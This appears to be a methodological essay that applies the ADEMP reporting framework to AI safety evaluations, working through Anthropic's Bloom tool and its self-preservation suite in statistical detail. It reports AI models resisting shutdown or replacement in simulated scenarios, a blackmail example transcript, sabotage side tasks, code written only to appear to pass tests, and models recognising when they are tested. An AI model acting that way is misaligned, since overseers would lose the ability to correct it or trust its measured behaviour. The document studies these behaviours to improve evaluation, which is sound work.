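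The threat and the decision fit under ADEMP's "aims", and elicitation fits under "methods", but independence doesn't fit naturally under any of the five headings. Even for the items that do fit, the experience of statisticians suggests that people often forget an item without its own heading.

### Empty forms and false reassurance

Any template adds work. In STREAM, a test with a language-model grader and a human baseline has to meet 18 criteria, and five more on interpretation can apply once to the whole report. Ten such tests in one report would require 185 answers. McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria need only a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Companies can also reuse some answers, such as the description of a threat. But safety teams often work to tight release schedules, so writing even short answers leaves less time for testing.

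Reuel and colleagues argue that forms of this kind duplicate work already done for system cards, and that evaluators have not widely adopted them. They instead automate the collection and accept incomplete records. They include only items likely to appear in published material, and leave decisions made before a test to preregistration systems. This reduces the burden, but software can't collect unpublished information. The 10.7% figure shows how much remains missing even when evaluators don't have to fill in a form.

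Carro and colleagues write that Eval Factsheets, an earlier questionnaire, can "wash questionable practices a posteriori, giving a false sense of quality". For example, an evaluator could run a test five ways, then accurately describe only the most flattering version. They propose that evaluators register their plan before running the test and explain any changes. This makes selective reporting easier to detect, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

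The two remedies are compatible. An evaluator could register her plan in a standard machine-readable format, and software could later compare it with the results and list the differences. She would write most of the information once, before she knew which choices would make the system look safe.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, which are harder to answer with a stock phrase. For example, one can ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. But ISED warns that rigid requirements can encourage gaming, and a company could still choose the tests that are easiest to document.

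McCaslin and colleagues also state that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, and that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. A high score means that an expert has enough information to find the flaws. The standard therefore helps only if someone with the necessary expertise reads the report, preferably before the company releases the model.

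## What would an ADEMP report of a published safety evaluation contain?

Bloom is an open-source tool that writes and runs tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. Anthropic released it in December 2025, with results for 16 AI models and a technical report. One of its test suites, on self-preservation, is a good worked example because Anthropic published enough detail to fill in much of an ADEMP report.

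### From a written configuration to a score

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a configuration file, which Anthropic calls a seed (unrelated to a random-number seed). The file describes the behaviour, includes any example transcripts, and specifies the language models to use and other settings. The evaluation then has four stages. In the understanding stage, a language model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour. In the ideation stage, it writes scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour, each with a situation and instructions for the model under test. In the rollout stage, it simulates the user and the software tools, adapting to what the tested model does. A run ends after a maximum number of turns, or earlier if the behaviour appears. In the judgment stage, a language model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly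 the behaviour is present.

Anthropic tested four behaviours. Delusional sycophancy means going along with a user's delusions, self-preferential bias means favouring oneself when asked to judge neutrally, and self-preservation means acting to resist shutdown or replacement. In the sabotage tests, the instructions tell the model to carry out a harmful side task in secret, so these tests measure ability and willingness to comply more than spontaneous malice. Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 runs for each model and behaviour, for a total of 19,200 runs. Their headline figure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more.

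According to Anthropic's announcement, the self-preservation rate was 7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, but 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, 85% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The self-preservation suite in ADEMP form

Anthropic used the suite to compare models, so the models are the methods in the table below. The last column lists what the technical report does not state. Some of these details may be in the configuration files, which Anthropic keeps in a public code repository.

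| Element | What Anthropic published | What a reader can infer | What the technical report leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Measure how often models resist shutdown or replacement | The aim is to estimate a rate, not just to prove that the behaviour can occur | Which rate would be too high, and what decision depends on it |
| Data-generating mechanism: scenarios | A definition of the behaviour, one example transcript, and Claude Opus 4.1 as the writer | Each suite probably has new scenarios | How many scenarios are variants of one another, and whether anyone removed any |
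| Data-generating mechanism: runs | Five turns, simulated tools, no simulated user, low reasoning effort for the tested model | Some runs may have ended before the fifth turn | Sampling settings, and the number and treatment of failed runs |
| Data-generating mechanism: grading | Claude Opus 4.1 as judge, with a threshold of 7 | The same judge scored every model | The judge's error rate at the threshold |
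| Estimand | The share of runs that score 7 or more | The rate covers scenarios that Opus 4.1 could write from this configuration | How the scenarios relate to real use |
| Methods | The models' names | Each model worked with Bloom's simulated tools, not inside a finished product | Exact versions, hosts and active safeguards |
| Performance measures | The elicitation rate, with a standard deviation across three suites | The plotted rate is the average of the three suites | The rate for each suite, and a standard error |

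Anthropic's announcement gives the number of models as 16, but its written description of the results chart gives 17. A table of exact model versions in the list of methods would resolve the discrepancy.

Gupta and colleagues advise researchers always to cite Bloom's results together with the configuration, because the configuration affected results in their own experiments. When they varied the number of example transcripts in a test of self-preferential bias, the rankings of four Claude models agreed only moderately (Kendall's W was 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement). Agreement fell to 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. The choice of evaluating model also affected a test for a planted habit of growing more and more cheerful during a conversation. Scores for models with and without the habit differed by about one point on the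 10-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about six points when other models ran them.

The self-preservation configuration includes one example, a blackmail transcript from an earlier study of models in simulated companies. A reader of the self-preservation results needs this transcript, since a different example might have produced different scenarios and rates. Such material can have large effects. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave extra material to the language model that runs tests in Petri, Bloom's companion tool, and measured how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks. Giving it a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score for one pair of models from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. Giving it transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark raised another pair's score from 1.7 to 6.1, and most of that increase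 also appeared when it received only a summary of the benchmark. They found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, and each average came from about 20 runs.

Bloom writes different scenarios each time it runs, even with the same configuration, unless a researcher reuses a saved set or chooses a mode with fixed single-turn prompts. Gupta and colleagues write that they generated three suites for each model, which suggests that every suite had its own scenarios. In that case, the 16 models were tested on up to 4,800 different self-preservation scenarios, and no two models were tested on the same set. But Gupta and colleagues don't state outright that they did this, and in another experiment they wrote the scenarios once and reused them.

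Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the environment and graded the transcripts, and it was also one of the models under test. Claude models had the lowest rates overall, so a reader might suspect favouritism. But Opus 4.1 gave itself one of the highest rates of self-preservation, so those results show no obvious sign of it. A second judge from another company would be a better check.

### What the rate refers to

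Write m for the model under test, c for the configuration, g for the model that writes, runs and grades the test, and x for a scenario. Then the estimand is

θ(m) = Σ P(x | c, g) · P(score ≥ 7 | x, m, g), summed over every scenario that g could write from c

For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimand θ is the probability that a new run would score 7 or more if Opus 4.1 wrote the scenario from the self-preservation configuration, played the environment for up to five turns, and scored the run. Replacing Opus 4.1 with another model changes the estimand, because θ depends on which model does these tasks.

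The rate that a Bloom suite reports can be much higher than the share of real shutdowns that a model would resist, because the ideation stage looks for situations likely to produce the behaviour and the rollout stage keeps trying to elicit it. Suppose one in 100,000 real sessions gives a model a similar opportunity, and it takes the opportunity 10% of the time. The behaviour would then occur in one in a million real sessions, although a Bloom suite would report 10%. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

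Gupta and colleagues also had the judge check all four suites for signs that models recognised the test. Only Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 showed them repeatedly. Some of the fall from 85% for Opus 4.1 to 10% for Opus 4.5 could therefore be because Opus 4.5 was better at recognising tests. But recognition doesn't guarantee a low rate, since Grok 4's rates were between 43% and 70% on the four behaviours.

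### What the error bars measure

If a model shows the behaviour in 30% of 100 independent runs, the standard error of that rate is

√( 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 ) = 4.6 percentage points

and the usual 95% interval extends from 21% to 39%. Anthropic's own statistical guidance encourages researchers to publish the standard error with every score. Bloom's charts instead show the standard deviation of the three suites' rates, which measures how much the rate varies from one suite to another. The plotted rate is an average of three suites, so its error should be smaller than that of a single suite.

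The conversion from one to the other depends on the scenarios. Suppose 20% of the scenarios a generator can create produce the behaviour in 90% of runs, and the other 80% produce it in 15% of runs. The overall rate is then 30%. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for three suites of 100 scenarios, with one run per scenario.

| | New scenarios in each suite | Same 100 scenarios in each suite |
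|---|---|---|
| Typical standard deviation across suites | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| That figure divided by √3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| True standard error of the average rate, over all scenarios the generator could write | 2.6 | 3.6 |

If each of the three suites uses new scenarios, the standard deviation across suites reflects both which scenarios the generator happened to write and the randomness of each run. Dividing it by √3 gives the correct standard error. If the suites reuse the same scenarios, the standard deviation reflects only the randomness of each run. This makes the error bar shorter, even though the estimate is less precise than it would be with new scenarios.

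As *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows, neither extra judges nor extra runs can remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scenarios. Bloom's scenarios seem to vary a good deal. When Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, some consistently produced the behaviour, others consistently did not, and those in between gave unstable results.

Other researchers have used Bloom with far fewer scenarios. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether models give harmful advice after a rude message, using 12 scenarios run 60 times each for every model and condition. If those scenarios varied as much as those in the example above, repeating all 720 runs would typically change the rate by only about 1.3 points, while writing 12 new scenarios would typically change it by about 9 points or more.

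The advantage of reusing scenarios is more precise comparisons between models. For two models that respond alike to every scenario in the example, with 300 runs each, the standard error of the difference between their rates is 3.7 points if they are tested on different scenarios and 2.8 points if they are tested on the same 300.

The 4.6-point figure also assumes that the runs in a suite are independent, but Bloom's diversity setting can make them less so. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 100 runs would contain 20 basic scenarios and four variants of each. If results within each group of five had a correlation of 0.4, the standard error for one suite would be 7.4 points. The published standard deviation has an advantage over the simple formula here, because differences between newly generated suites already reflect this clustering.

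But three suites are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the true value is 4.6 points, an estimate from three suites will fall between 0.7 and 8.8 points 95% of the time. About one time in six it will be below 2 points, making the result look much more stable than it is. Gupta and colleagues could get a steadier estimate from their existing data. For each model, they could divide the variance across suites by the variance expected from independent runs, then average this ratio over all 16 models.

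The largest differences between models don't depend on these details. Assuming the 300 runs per model were independent, the 95% Wilson interval is 7% to 14% for Opus 4.5 and 81% to 89% for Opus 4.1. But the gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview is three percentage points, or 1.3 times its standard error, so the data don't show which model has the lower rate.

All three suites share the same configuration, evaluating model, and judge. If Opus 4.1 misses a subtle kind of resistance, it will do so in every suite, and neither the standard deviation nor the standard error will show the mistake.

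A later version of Bloom makes it easier to separate these sources of error. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had integrated Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Meridian Labs' *Pipeline* explains that the new version saves the scenarios as text files, which users can edit and reuse. Users can also delete scenarios they consider unrealistic, a filter that an ADEMP report should disclose. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents an option to run each scenario several times, which lets an evaluator measure how much of the variation comes from the scenarios. By default, the software averages the scores for each scenario, but users can keep the highest score instead, which changes the estimand.

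### How accurate is Bloom?

To judge Bloom's accuracy, we have to treat Bloom itself as the method and compare its results with a known answer. Gupta and colleagues did this in two ways.

Gupta and colleagues first scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 language models judging the same transcripts. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers had refined the judging instructions in response to the Claude models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this is probably part of why those two models did best.

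A rank correlation shows whether the judge puts transcripts in the right order, but the elicitation rate depends on which ones score 7 or more. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would keep an almost perfect rank correlation while raising every 6 to the threshold. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 agreed with them most often on the low and high groups, and they found no systematic error in the few cases where they and the model put a transcript in opposite groups, one low and the other high. They don't report the judge's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold, and 40 transcripts could give only rough values. If 20 of them deserved a high score and the judge gave one to 18 of those, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 70% to 97%. The sample covered 12 behaviours,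 so only a handful of transcripts can have been about self-preservation.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether judges scored the same transcript consistently. They had each judge score 50 transcripts five times, varying the prompts slightly so that the software couldn't reuse stored work. The Claude models hardly ever changed a score. GPT-5 changed its scores much more, especially for self-preservation and for reasoning that didn't match the model's actions. Consistency makes the results easier to repeat, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct.

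For the second check, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show one of ten quirks, then used Bloom to compare them with the same models without those instructions. They hid the instructions from the judge. They generated three suites of 50 runs for each version. The table gives approximate elicitation rates for four of the quirks. Where there are two figures, one is for suites with example transcripts and the other for suites without.

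| Quirk | Ordinary model | Model told to show the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the dignity of objects | 0% | 68–72% |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 0% | 43–45% |
| Writing code that only appears to pass its tests | 39% | 86–87% |
| Promoting itself | 65% | 57% |

Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the other version. The rates near 0% also show that, for some behaviours, Bloom seldom raises false alarms on an ordinary model.

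This experiment tests whether Bloom can detect a difference, but it doesn't show whether the measured rates are accurate, because nobody knows how often the instructed model really defers to users who are wrong. A measured rate of 43% could mean that the instructions worked in 43% of runs, or that they worked in 80% and the judge missed almost half. The ten quirks did not include self-preservation, and the test was easier than a real search because Gupta and colleagues used the same description to instruct the quirky model and to tell Bloom what to look for.

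Gupta and colleagues also used Bloom to reproduce the ranking of four Claude models by self-preferential bias in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they had supplied examples that copied the earlier test's format, so the agreement shows that Bloom can imitate a known test. It is weaker evidence about suites for which no earlier test exists.

The entry on accuracy for the self-preservation suite would record that the judge usually ranks transcripts as people do, that Bloom can tell clearly different models apart on other behaviours, and that the judge's error rate at the threshold of 7 is unknown. People could measure this rate by grading a random sample of the suite's 4,800 transcripts, plus extra transcripts scored 6 or 7, where mistakes change the result.

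### A blank template

The template below follows the five elements, divides the data-generating mechanism into three parts, and adds rows for accuracy and independence. An evaluator can complete the first seven rows before the test and the rest afterwards. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer because readers learn more from it than from a missing row.

| Element | Questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Which behaviour or ability is under test, and what threat does it relate to? Is the aim to show that something can happen, estimate how often it happens or find the worst case? What decision depends on the result? | |
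| Data-generating mechanism: tasks | Who or what wrote the tasks, from what instructions and examples? How many are there in each family, and with what weights? Which tasks did anyone remove, and why? Do repetitions and systems share tasks? | |
| Data-generating mechanism: runs | What are the starting state, tools, network access, simulated users, limits and number of attempts? How did the evaluator check them? | |
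| Data-generating mechanism: grading | Which grader, version, rule and threshold apply? How does the rule treat refusals and unfinished runs? | |
| Estimand | What is the exact quantity, and over which tasks? Does it describe only these tasks, others from the same source, or real use? | |
| Methods | Which systems are under test, with what versions, hosts, scaffolds, settings and safeguards? How much effort went into eliciting their abilities? | |
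| Independence and planning | Who ran and paid for the test? When did they register a plan? | |
| Performance measures | What is the result for each system, and how many runs finished? What is the standard error, and does it cover new tasks or only new runs? | |
| Accuracy of the evaluation | How often is the grader wrong near the threshold? What did the test report for systems with known behaviour? How often did systems recognise the test? How often would it clear a system that it should flag? | |
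| Changes to the plan | What changed after the plan was registered, and would the original plan have given a different result? | |
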